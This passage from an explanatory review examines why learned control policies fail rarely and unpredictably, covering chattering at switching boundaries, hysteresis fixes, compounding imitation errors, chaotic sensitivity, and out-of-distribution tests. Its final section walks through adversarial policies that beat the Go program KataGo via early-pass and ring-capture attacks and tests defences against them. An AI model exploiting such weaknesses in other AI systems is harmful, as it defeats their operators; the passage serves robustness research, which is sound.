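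Keeping both options is also useful because the policy's preferred side may be blocked. Small corrections can keep a robot from hitting a wall, but it needs a large change of route to get past. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) tests a filter, a program that checks a policy's planned movement and corrects it if it looks unsafe. A version that could choose among the policy's alternative routes reached a goal in 98 or 99 of 100 scenarios, depending on how far ahead it looked, and never collided. When a wall blocked the preferred side, a comparison filter that could not redirect the robot to the other side succeeded in 0 of 50 scenarios. In one such episode, a filter limited to a single route stopped the robot.

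### How noise holds a vehicle at the boundary

A policy that switches abruptly at a boundary is safe from every starting point only if the measurements reliably show which side the system is on. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) studied the effect of small measurement errors. In its obstacle task, a vehicle moves forward at a constant speed of 1 while a deep Q-network chooses its sideways speed from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The network learned to steer left when the vehicle's sideways position, y, was positive and right when it was negative. With noise of magnitude 0.1 added to the measurement of y, the vehicle passed the obstacle when it started at y = 0.15 or y = −0.15, but crashed when it started at y = 0.

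The crash is an example of *chattering*, rapid switching back and forth between actions at a boundary. Suppose the vehicle is slightly to the left of the centre line, but the noisy reading places it on the right. The policy steers right, and the vehicle crosses the line. If the next reading places it on the left, the policy steers left and brings it back. The sideways movements cancel out, but the vehicle keeps moving forward and hits the obstacle.

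The earlier point that a correct switch loses no value relies on left and right having equal values at y = 0, and those values assume that the vehicle then completes the turn. Each reversal leaves it less room to get around the obstacle, and the small losses add up to a collision.

Their other task has continuous actions. A point moves around a circle towards a target, and its reward falls as its angular distance from the target grows. From the position directly opposite the target, both directions are equally short. A policy trained with PPO moved the point to the target from starts well to either side of this position, even with noise of 0.1. When the point started exactly there, it was still nearby after four seconds. The vehicle in the obstacle task doesn't have that much time, because it keeps moving forward.

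Random noise in the position reading makes an abruptly switching policy continuous on average. Suppose the policy steers left at speed 1 when the reading is positive and right at speed 1 when it is negative, and the error in the reading is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. At a true position y within this range, the policy steers left with probability (0.1 + y)/0.2, so its average speed to the left is y/0.1, or 10y, the same as that of a continuous policy with k = 10. Individual errors also push the vehicle from side to side, so whether it escapes from the centre in time depends partly on chance.

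Noise that keeps changing sign can hold the system at the boundary indefinitely. de Priester and Sanfelice (2025), in *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, give an example with a point on a line and targets at −1 and 1. Each target has its own policy, and a supervisor always selects the policy with the higher estimated value. When they added an error of 0.3 that changed sign every 0.05 seconds, runs that started near zero stayed there. Without the error, every simulated run reached a target.

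They also identify which boundaries can trap a system. The two policies must be equally good at the boundary, and following either one must raise its own value while lowering the other's. In the example, the supervisor also changes policy near −1.6 and 1.6, but both policies push the point in the same direction there, so it passes through. The boundary at x = 6 in the fog example would not trap the car either if the fog thickens regardless of what the car does. A noisy fog sensor could make the car repeatedly brake and release near 6, but the car would not stay at the boundary.

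The problem also occurs with richer observations. In *MultiHyRL*, de Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024) trained a vehicle with PPO to avoid obstacles using a simplified overhead image and its distance and direction to the target. Even without noise, the vehicle failed to get past an obstacle when it headed for the obstacle's centre, because the policy was continuous. With an error of 0.1 in its perceived position, it chattered and got stuck. They argue that training against noisy or adversarial observations cannot solve this. A policy without memory still has to choose a side from the current observation, so a small error near the boundary can reverse its choice.

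### Adding memory to the policy

De Priester and colleagues' 2022 remedy is *hysteresis*, a switching rule with memory that changes back only after the state has moved some distance past the boundary. Their method has seven steps:

1. Train a policy on all states with any standard algorithm.
2. Find the critical points, where a small change in the state sends the system in opposite directions.
3. Divide the states into two sets that meet at these points.
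4. Assign each set the part of the policy that applies there. In the circle task, one part moves clockwise and the other anticlockwise.
5. Run the system backwards in time from near the critical points, once under each part of the policy. Add the states it reaches beyond the dividing line to that part's set, so that the two sets overlap.
6. Train a new policy on each enlarged set, starting from the original policy.
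7. Combine the new policies with a stored variable that records which one is active. Change it only when the measured state leaves the active policy's set.

Suppose the overlap in the obstacle task runs from y = −0.15 to 0.15, and the policy that passes on the left is active. A vehicle at y = 0 gets noisy readings between −0.1 and 0.1. None of them is below −0.15, so the same policy stays active and the vehicle moves steadily left. If the stored variable had selected the other policy, the vehicle would have moved right despite the same noise.

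In the circle task, half a second of backward simulation produced an overlap from 0.87π to 1.13π, about 0.82 radians wide. With noise of 0.1, de Priester and colleagues found that the new controller reached the target from every starting point they tried, including the one where PPO got stuck. It also steered past the obstacle from the starting point where the Q-network crashed. From y = 0.055 and y = −0.055, the initial value of the stored variable determined which side of the obstacle it passed, so the overlap in that task was at least 0.11 wide.

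They state that the overlap must be wider than the magnitude of the noise, but this may be too little in the worst case. If a reading can be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, two readings of a stationary vehicle can differ by 0.2. An overlap of 0.11 could then let the controller switch in both directions while the vehicle stays still. An overlap wider than 0.2 rules this out. The circle task has plenty of margin, but the obstacle starts alone do not show that the overlap there is wide enough.

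Hysteresis reduces performance a little because the controller sometimes keeps the slightly worse action. In the fog example, an overlap from 5.8 to 6.2 would lower the action value by at most 0.2. Hysteresis also requires additional training, but De Priester and colleagues argue that training the two new policies takes no more computation than training the original, since neither has to learn the jump.

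Finding the boundary is the harder requirement. Both original tasks have very few dimensions and mirror-symmetric rewards, so the boundary is close to where symmetry predicts. A policy that receives camera images may have many boundaries in unknown places. *MultiHyRL* extends the method to several obstacles by solving the problem for one obstacle and transferring the solution to the others. The main version requires stationary obstacles of equal size, spaced so that the vehicle never detects more than one at once. Its noise affects only the vehicle's perceived position and orientation, so it does not include problems such as a blurred image.

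de Priester and Sanfelice avoid having to map the boundary by using a timer. After a switch, the chosen policy stays active for a minimum time, which the supervisor sets by predicting how the state will develop. It switches again only if it predicts that another policy will be significantly better. They derive conditions under which this prevents chattering for noise up to some limit, and their simulations support the result. Each available policy must already be able to reach a target by itself, and the prediction requires a usable model of the system.

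Less direct evidence from other controllers supports the use of memory. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) reports one experiment in which removing hysteresis made a mobile robot with a learned Q-table reverse its heading more often and turn more in total. *A Safe Hybrid Control Framework for Car-like Robot with Guaranteed Global Path-Invariance* (2025) uses hysteresis in a hand-designed controller because switching without memory is sensitive to arbitrarily small noise. Kussaba and colleagues found the same sensitivity when controlling rotation, and in their simulation, chattering in an object's orientation also disturbed its position. Engineers can also use hysteresis when a learned policy hands control to a fallback controller.

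Adding noise can also help a system escape the points where a smooth controller would get stuck, as in *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds*. This suits a robot that can wait in front of an obstacle, but a vehicle moving at constant speed may reach the obstacle before it escapes.

### Why data are scarce beside these boundaries

A good policy moves away from such a boundary on both sides, so training data near it should be sparse, even when the boundary runs through the middle of the training distribution. This is an inference from the dynamics, but the invented example shows roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose the cars start evenly spread across the road and k = 4. The density of cars at the centre line falls to 14% of its initial value after half a second, and to 1.8% by the time they reach the obstacle. If a jumping policy instead moves every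 car away from the line at 1 m/s, no car remains within 5 cm of it after 0.05 seconds.

Training data is scarcest close to the obstacle, where mistakes are also most serious. Slightly misplacing the boundary between steering left and steering right sends a few cars around the longer side when they are far away, but a car sent the wrong way close to the obstacle may no longer have room to turn.

Avoiding violations can reduce the useful data further, as it did for the Pong agent that forgot its forbidden zone. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle, in which policies trained under safety constraints get worse at estimating which states are safe as violations become rarer.

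Random exploration counters this by pushing some cars back towards the centre line, and starting more training runs there would also help. Neither Zou and colleagues nor de Priester and colleagues report how their training data were distributed around the boundary, so the size of the shortage in real agents is unknown.

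## Why are the resulting failures occasional?

A wrongly placed boundary causes a failure only when several unlikely things happen in one episode. The system has to enter the region where the policy is unreliable, the policy has to take a wrong action there, and the system has to fail to recover. The failure rate per episode is therefore a product:

P(failure) = P(enter) × P(wrong action, given entry) × P(no recovery, given a wrong action)

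Suppose a car meets dense enough fog on one journey in 1,000, takes a wrong action on 30% of those journeys, and fails to recover from half of its wrong actions. In a million journeys after deployment, about 1,000 meet such fog, 300 include a wrong action and 150 end in failure, which is a failure rate of 0.015%.

If the policy always takes the highest-valued action, the 30% is the share of visits that pass through states where the policy ranks the actions wrongly. The same input would produce the same mistake every time, but the failures look random because the car rarely meets those states. They can also cluster, since one foggy morning may put hundreds of cars in the region at once.

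### What a clean test can show

The chance that 1,000 independent test journeys contain no failure is (1 − 0.00015)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, so most tests of this size would miss the fault.

The average return is no more helpful for detecting the fault. Suppose a successful journey earns 100 on average and a failed one earns 0. The fault lowers the expected average from 100 to 99.985. If the returns of ordinary journeys have a standard deviation of 10, the average over 1,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.32, about 20 times the drop. Even if each failure scored −1,000, the expected average would fall by only 0.165.

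To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs a test long enough that a policy with exactly that rate would complete it without a failure at most 5% of the time. If n is the number of episodes, this means 0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be about 30,000. In general, the number of failure-free episodes needed is about 3 divided by the rate. A test of 1,000 journeys without a failure therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 333, which is 20 times the car's true rate. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 47,000 journeys in total to make the original claim.

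The calculation assumes that the journeys are independent, that the policy stays fixed, and that each condition is as common in testing as in use. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy for rare conditions. If the simulator produces dense fog on one journey in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the car has about a 64% chance of completing 30,000 simulated journeys without a failure, even though its real failure rate is above the claimed limit. Testers can avoid running many of these journeys by starting episodes inside suspect regions, if they know where those are.

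### How one wrong action leads to others

The chance of recovery depends on what the policy does after its mistake. A car that wrongly brakes may stop in its lane, in fog, with traffic approaching from behind. The policy rarely encountered such states in training, so its next action is less reliable than the decision to brake.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this effect for policies that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. If mistakes did not affect later states, they would add at most Tε to the expected cost of a task with T steps. The paper's bound on this added cost is T²ε, because a mistake can lead to states that the expert never visited.

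*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) informally derives a bound of T²ε on the expected loss. The first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If the policy is lost from then on, it incurs the maximum loss on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying this loss by its probability and summing over t gives at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the sum is about 4.9 and the bound is 10. Without compounding, the expected loss would be at most 0.1.

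Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do reach this quadratic growth. They also prove a milder bound, uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learned policy itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. With u = 5, the bound in the example is 0.5. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

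A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to recover from common mistakes because it makes them during training. The milder bound therefore probably describes its behaviour in familiar states better. Near the edge of its training data, the agent has made few mistakes to learn from, so it is more like a policy trained only on expert demonstrations. This comparison is an inference, because both bounds were proved for imitation learning.

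### When small errors grow exponentially

These bounds count wrong actions, which suits a choice between "continue" and "brake". A policy that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the expert exactly, so the size of its errors matters more than their frequency. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H.

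The main result covers strongly stable systems, in which disturbances die out both without control and under the expert's control. Even for these systems, there are tasks where a smooth policy's error in use is at least C · 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps and C is a constant. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130. If the system may be unstable without control, the factor can be 2ᴴ, which exceeds 1,000 after ten steps. No method that learns only from expert recordings can avoid this in the worst case.

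The proof uses two systems whose expert recordings look identical. The recordings contain movement in one direction only, so they don't show how the expert would respond to an error in the other direction. Let a be the learned policy's response to that error. For one choice of the constants in the construction, each step multiplies the error by 1.4 + a in one system and by a − 0.9 in the other. The error shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires a to be below −0.4 in the first system and above −0.1 in the second, so no response works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the error 15% larger at each step and about 16 times as large after 20 steps.

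Taking no action would be safe in both systems, because an interaction between the two directions damps the error. A policy that copies the expert in the recorded direction cancels this interaction. In simulations of a system built this way, Simchowitz and colleagues found that during training, error rose when the policy controlled the system, while error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions performed better than every learned policy they tested.

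These are worst-case tasks. The 1.05ᴴ result applies only to smooth policies without memory whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state, and it assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions and can't experiment with it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth if the expert's data are spread widely enough around its usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) describes two practical ways to avoid the problem. If the system is stable without control, the policy can commit to short sequences of actions. Otherwise, the expert can demonstrate with some noise added to its actions, so that the data include small errors and their corrections.

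The policies here are smooth, so the argument does not require an abrupt switch. But growing errors can carry a system out of familiar states and across a switching boundary it would not otherwise have reached.

### Commitment, dithering and drift

A boundary can contribute to a failure in several ways. One is a *wrong commitment*, in which the policy crosses into the wrong action region once and then acts consistently. For example, a car may choose the blocked side of an obstacle and steer well afterward. The outcome depends mostly on whether it can still reverse the decision when the blockage becomes visible.

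*Dithering* is switching repeatedly between two plans that would each have worked. Rapid dithering is called chattering. A robot can also dither slowly, for example if it keeps walking partway to one door and then turning back towards the other until it runs out of time.

A failure can appear suddenly even though its cause was present from the start, because slow drift can look harmless for most of an episode. Suppose a robot starts 1 mm off its path, the error grows by 5% per step, and the policy switches to a harmful action when the error reaches 10 cm. After 47 steps, the error is only about 1 cm. It reaches 5 cm at around step 80 and 10 cm about 15 steps later.

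Replaying the episode in a simulator can help distinguish these cases. If the robot committed to the wrong plan, correcting its action where it crossed the boundary should prevent the failure. If it dithered between plans, correcting one action does little, but making it keep to either plan should work. If it drifted, a correction at the boundary may come too late, and the robot needs many small corrections earlier.

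### Sensitivity in familiar states

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly tiny differences grow in simulated robots controlled by trained policies. Their measure was the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average exponential rate at which two almost identical runs move apart. If the runs start a distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

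d(t) ≈ d₀ · exp(λt)

as long as it remains small. A negative λ means that the runs converge, and a positive λ means that they separate. A system with many state variables has one exponent for each independent direction, and the largest determines how fast nearby runs separate. If the largest is positive but the sum of all of them is negative, the system is *chaotic*: nearby runs diverge but stay within a limited set of states. If the sum is positive too, the system is unstable.

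*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ as roughly the time after which predictions of the state become meaningless. The exact limit also depends on how accurate the starting measurement is. With λ = 0.16, an initial difference of 0.0001 takes about 58 steps to reach 1. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would add only 14 steps.

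Young and Pugeault trained three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems: moving a point mass, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on futures predicted by the model. The simulations contained no randomness. For each of three training seeds, they changed 20 starting states by 0.0001 and tracked the resulting differences for 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten steps to keep them small.

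Without a controller, the largest exponent was zero in every task. SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents in the point-mass and pole tasks, so small differences disappeared. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic in those tasks, but its rewards remained stable because the state kept moving within a high-reward region. In all four walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion and rewards.

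In one test, Young and Pugeault started a SAC-controlled walker from the same position each time, changing only the angle of its torso by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs diverged significantly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably. The policy performed well on average, so a single score would have hidden this variation.

To reduce the sensitivity, they changed how Dreamer V3 trains its policy. Dreamer V3's model predicts three futures from each state, and the new training objective penalizes the policy when those futures differ. The table gives the results without and with this penalty. The numbers of steps are calculated from the exponents, and the highest possible reward is 1,000.

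| Task | Largest exponent | Steps for a difference to grow tenfold | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 71 → shrinks | 870 → 881 |
| Pole, balance | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 92 → 100 | 979 → 971 |
| Pole, swing up | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 155 → 98 | 781 → 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 14 → 35 | 973 → 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 14 → 16 | 949 → 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 17 → 21 | 646 → 698 |
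| Cheetah, run | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 68 → 81 | 738 → 675 |

The exponent fell in six tasks, but it became negative in only one. Young and Pugeault also added random noise to every observation in six of the tasks. The penalty improved rewards in four of them and made little difference for the standing walker and the cheetah. A lower exponent at the start of an episode was an unreliable guide to performance under continual noise. The standing walker had the largest improvement in stability of the six but no clear gain under noise, while the swing-up task gained under noise even though its exponent had risen.

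The starting states came from the tasks' normal starting distribution, so this sensitivity also occurs in familiar states. It doesn't require an abrupt switch. An exponent of 0.16 means that differences grow by about 17% per step, which a smooth policy can cause when its small changes in action combine with the robot's dynamics. Different endings from two nearly identical runs therefore aren't enough to show a switching boundary. A better test is to compare the runs' actions at the same moment, while their states are still almost the same.

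*GIFT*, a later paper by Young and Pugeault (2026), attributes part of the instability to rewards that constrain only some aspects of the state. For example, the reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. They recorded 128 runs of each trained policy, selected the run with the highest reward, and trained the policy further to follow that run in every observed dimension. For a walking humanoid controlled by SAC, the exponent fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034 and the average reward rose from 920 to 940. In one pair of runs from the same starting position, the original policy fell over and the retrained one stayed upright, which shows how sensitivity can produce an occasional failure.

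The results for PPO were mixed. Retraining lowered the walking robot's reward from 961 to 904 without improving its stability. On the humanoid tasks, PPO had scored below 100 before retraining, so its low exponents there are weak evidence about skilled control. Young and Pugeault also warn that the method may work poorly when a run starts far from the recorded one, so it may protect least at the edge of the training distribution.

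### Policies one update away from failure

A policy can also be sensitive to small changes in its weights. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies from training runs of TD3, SAC and PPO. They made 1,000 copies of each policy and updated each copy once, using a different batch of training data. They ran every updated copy from the same starting state in a deterministic simulator, so any variation in return came from the update.

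For many policies, most updates made little difference but some caused a collapse. Rahn and colleagues counted a return as a failure if it was less than half the most common return. The failure rate reached roughly 10% for some policies. They call the surroundings of such a policy a *noisy neighbourhood*. Policies with similar average returns could have very different failure rates. For example, a policy that earns 4,000 after every update has the same average as one that earns 4,400 after 90% of updates and 400 after the other 10%.

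Successful and failing runs from the same neighbourhood usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing robot made a sudden misstep. A two-legged walker fell, which ended its episode. A cheetah-like robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. The reward curves are consistent with the policy committing to a wrong action, but they would look much the same after a slow drift that did not affect reward.

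These experiments change the policy and keep the starting state fixed, so they do not measure abrupt switches directly. They are still relevant because an update can move a switching boundary past a state on the policy's usual path, as in policy churn. Testing one version of a policy therefore provides only limited information about the next.

Rahn and colleagues reduced the failure rate by rejecting updates that made the worst outcomes in the neighbourhood worse. This requires many trial updates and simulated runs for every update that training keeps. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried an approach with PPO that needs less computation. Their agent predicts the whole distribution of returns from a state, and training penalizes states whose predicted distribution is lopsided or contains many extreme outcomes. They measured the standard deviation of returns after single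 updates, averaged over ten training seeds.

| Robot | PPO | Rejecting bad updates | Penalizing extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty on extreme outcomes reduced the spread by about 75% for Hopper and Walker2D, with similar final returns, but increased it by 56% for HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps when PPO's value estimates do not track the variation in returns. In support of this, the correlation between the two was strongest for HalfCheetah (0.74) and weakest for Walker2D (0.20). But Ant and Hopper had almost equal correlations, about 0.5, and the penalty reduced the spread by 27% for Ant and 75% for Hopper. With only four tasks, the explanation remains tentative. A smaller standard deviation also doesn't guarantee fewer failures,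 since losing unusually good results also reduces it.

The training method may affect how much change a policy can tolerate. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how large random changes to a policy's weights must be before half of the changed copies can no longer solve the task. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a policy by testing randomly altered copies of it, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the thresholds. This is plausible because evolution strategies favour policies that still perform well when their weights are slightly altered. The comparison covers only simple control problems and small grid worlds, and it excludes policies that had not already solved their task.

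## What have experiments on trained agents shown?

Ordinary test runs rarely reach the edge of the training distribution, so several research groups have placed trained agents there on purpose. Many of the agents failed after changes that a person would barely notice. Most of the studies recorded the agents' scores but not their actions, so it is hard to tell whether abrupt switches caused the failures.

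### Small changes that disable a capable agent

Witty and colleagues built a copy of Amidar that they could edit before play began, and trained a deep Q-network on the unedited version. In their example, filling in one of the board's 88 line segments cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. Starting the player at a random free position, away from the enemies, lowered the reward about as much.

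The agent normally keeps moving, but after these two edits a single segment made it stand still most of the time, and it often lost the game without crossing any segments.

Filling in segments of the board or starting from random positions did not make the game much harder. New agents that Witty and colleagues trained under these conditions earned 77% and 90%, respectively, of the original agent's normal reward. But an agent trained on boards without enemies earned only 14%, so one can't conclude much about the original agent from a low score on such boards.

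The network also overestimated how well it would do from unfamiliar states. Its errors in the normal game were small and centred on zero, but after the edits they were large and positive, and largest when rewards were lowest. This fits the earlier argument that an agent does not correct values it never tests, but overestimation alone does not show that the network ranked the actions wrongly.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, found similar fragility in Overcooked, a game in which one policy controls two cooks who make and deliver onion soup. They changed only the starting kitchen, with at most three additions. Each addition put an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or onions in an empty pot. The cooks could have produced any of these kitchens during normal play.

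Random additions reduced the average score from 342 to 88 on a layout called Coordination Ring, and from 400 to 36 on one called Cross. Across all six layouts, they cut the score by 74% to 96%. They did more harm when Wang and Liu excluded those that the agent had often met in its own games, which suggests that unfamiliarity was part of the problem.

Wang and Liu also chose additions deliberately, by estimating how much each one would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions. These reduced the scores further on every layout, to 37 on Coordination Ring and 5 on Cross. This is some evidence that the additions did harm by changing the agent's actions rather than by getting in the cooks' way. But the estimate uses only the policy's slope at the original kitchen, so it cannot show whether the actions changed smoothly or jumped. Wang and Liu observed that the agents more often lost their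 abilities than pursued a wrong goal, but they reported only scores, which cannot distinguish a cook who freezes from one who keeps carrying the same onion back and forth, because both would score close to zero.

### States that another agent can handle

An agent may score low after a shift only because no agent could have done well from the new state. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, ruled this out by starting each agent partway through another agent's successful run. They trained 160 agents on four simulated robots, using ten random seeds for each combination of robot and algorithm. An agent failed if the robot fell or otherwise ended the episode early. The table compares agents that continued from their own states with agents that took over from others trained by the same algorithm.

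| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC, after taking over | PPO, own states | PPO, after taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2D | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The agents differed only in their random seeds, and each controlled the robot well from states it had reached itself. Lan and colleagues watched the humanoids and found that each agent balanced by holding the upper body in its own fixed posture. An agent that took over had to move the robot from the previous agent's posture into its own without letting it fall. The four-legged ant is hard to tip over, so the new agent had more time to recover.

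Six humanoid agents had such different postures that their states hardly overlapped in a two-dimensional map. The handover was therefore a much larger change of state than one filled segment in Amidar. It shows that these agents are competent only in a narrow range of states, but it does not show abrupt switching, because any large change of action followed a large change of state.

Lan and colleagues also tested whether the agents failed because they had been trained on too few postures. They trained new SAC humanoids that began most episodes from other agents' states, then tested them on states from agents not used in training. With states from one other agent, the failure rate rose from 38% to 56%, perhaps because the new humanoids overfitted to that agent's posture. It then fell to 42% with two agents, 24% with four and 11% with eight, and was 13% with sixteen. A lack of varied data therefore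 explains most of these failures. Humanoids trained with noisy observations instead still failed in 63% to 77% of takeovers.

In unfamiliar states, the SAC agents' value estimates fell, whereas those in Amidar rose. A humanoid agent's estimate averaged 590 in its own states, 305 in other SAC agents' states from which it succeeded, and 103 in those from which it failed. When it succeeded, it did almost as well as the agents whose states it started from, so its estimate was too low.

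### When performance declines gradually

Some agents lose performance gradually as the shift grows. In *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained controllers for a simulated network of 12 bus lines. At each stop, the controller sets a holding time of 0 to 60 seconds to keep the buses evenly spaced. They trained the controllers on normal passenger demand and tested them on up to 50 times that demand.

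The return in this task is negative, so it is easier to read as a cost. The median cost over ten seeds rose for one version, a standard ReLU network with stabilized training.

| Demand, as a multiple of normal | Median cost | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770,000 | |
| 2 | 776,000 | 1% |
| 5 | 827,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 919,000 | 19% |
| 20 | 1,076,000 | 40% |
| 50 | 1,314,000 | 71% |

These results do not look like a sudden failure. Even a perfect controller would have higher costs with 50 times as many passengers, and the study doesn't include one for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from bad decisions. The total also covers five hours of driving on 12 lines, so it could hide sudden changes in individual holding times.

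Some controllers also did worse than the median. Ten controllers had an "arithmetic" output layer, designed to extrapolate better. At 20 times normal demand, their median cost was 1.10 million, but one had a cost of 1.85 million. Zhang and colleagues say they cannot establish the cause from the returns. A record of that controller's holding times might show it.

The analysis of one strong controller's actions covered only normal demand. A linear formula fitted to half of the 47,247 decisions explained 70% of the variation in holding time in the other half. The controller therefore responded fairly smoothly where it had training data, but it is unclear whether it still did so at 20 times normal demand.

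A second test produced a much sharper drop. The researchers trained a one-legged hopping robot without wind and then pushed its torso sideways with a constant force. With a force equal to the torso's weight, the median return of the stabilized ReLU version fell from 1,008 to 317. Doubling the force reduced it only to 270. Most of the loss therefore occurred between no wind and the weakest wind tested, a range the study didn't measure. The study used only three seeds and again had no reference controller to show what return was achievable.

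### A bound on how far the action can move

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a policy's action can depart from a reference. Let x₀ be a state in the training data, x an unfamiliar state and d the displacement between them. If π is the policy and π_ref the reference, then

‖π(x) − π_ref(x)‖ ≤ δ + ε‖d‖ + (L/2)‖d‖²

Here δ is the largest possible difference between the two actions at x₀, ε is the largest difference between their slopes there, and L limits how fast the difference in slopes can grow with distance. At distance s from x₀, the slopes differ by at most ε + Ls. Integrating this bound over s from 0 to ‖d‖ gives the last two terms.

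By default, the reference is the policy's own straight-line continuation from x₀, which makes δ and ε zero. Suppose L is 0.1 and the straight line predicts a hold of 30 seconds at x. The controller's action runs from −1 to 1, which corresponds to holds of 0 to 60 seconds, so an action difference of 0.1 is 3 seconds. At a distance of 2, the bound is 0.2 and the hold must be between 24 and 36 seconds. At a distance of 4.5, the bound is slightly more than 1, which allows any hold.

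A true jump has no finite L, so a proof that L is small, together with a gentle slope at x₀, would rule out an abrupt switch nearby. But L must hold along the whole path from x₀ to x, including the part outside the training data, so checking the policy only in familiar states cannot prove it.

The bound also leaves out much of what an operator would want to know:

- It does not cover the arithmetic controller in the bus tests. That network contains units whose slope jumps, and Zhang and colleagues report no finite L for it. They designed a smoother version with a computable bound, but their results do not include it.
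- It limits the distance from the reference, which may itself be a bad policy. A straight-line continuation can be as wrong as the steep line in the fog example.
- It applies to the policy's deterministic action, so it does not cover actions drawn at random or the return of a whole episode.
- The demand multiplier is not the distance d. Doubling the number of passengers changes the controller's 15 inputs by different amounts, so the bound cannot be drawn on the table of costs.

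It does not apply to a choice between "continue" and "brake" either, since such a policy has no slope at its switching boundary.

### Weak regions in a superhuman Go program

The agents described so far were ordinary research agents, and a better one might not have these weaknesses. Go is a good place to test this because KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo improves on both by searching ahead. Search is measured in *visits* per move.

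In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query the copy's network but not see its weights. The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then repeated the training against the protected version and found a different weakness.

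The new attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is well above the level of the best human players. It also won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

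KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two of their own by training new attackers against each. For one of their own, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer.

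| Defended program | Best new ring attack: games won | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

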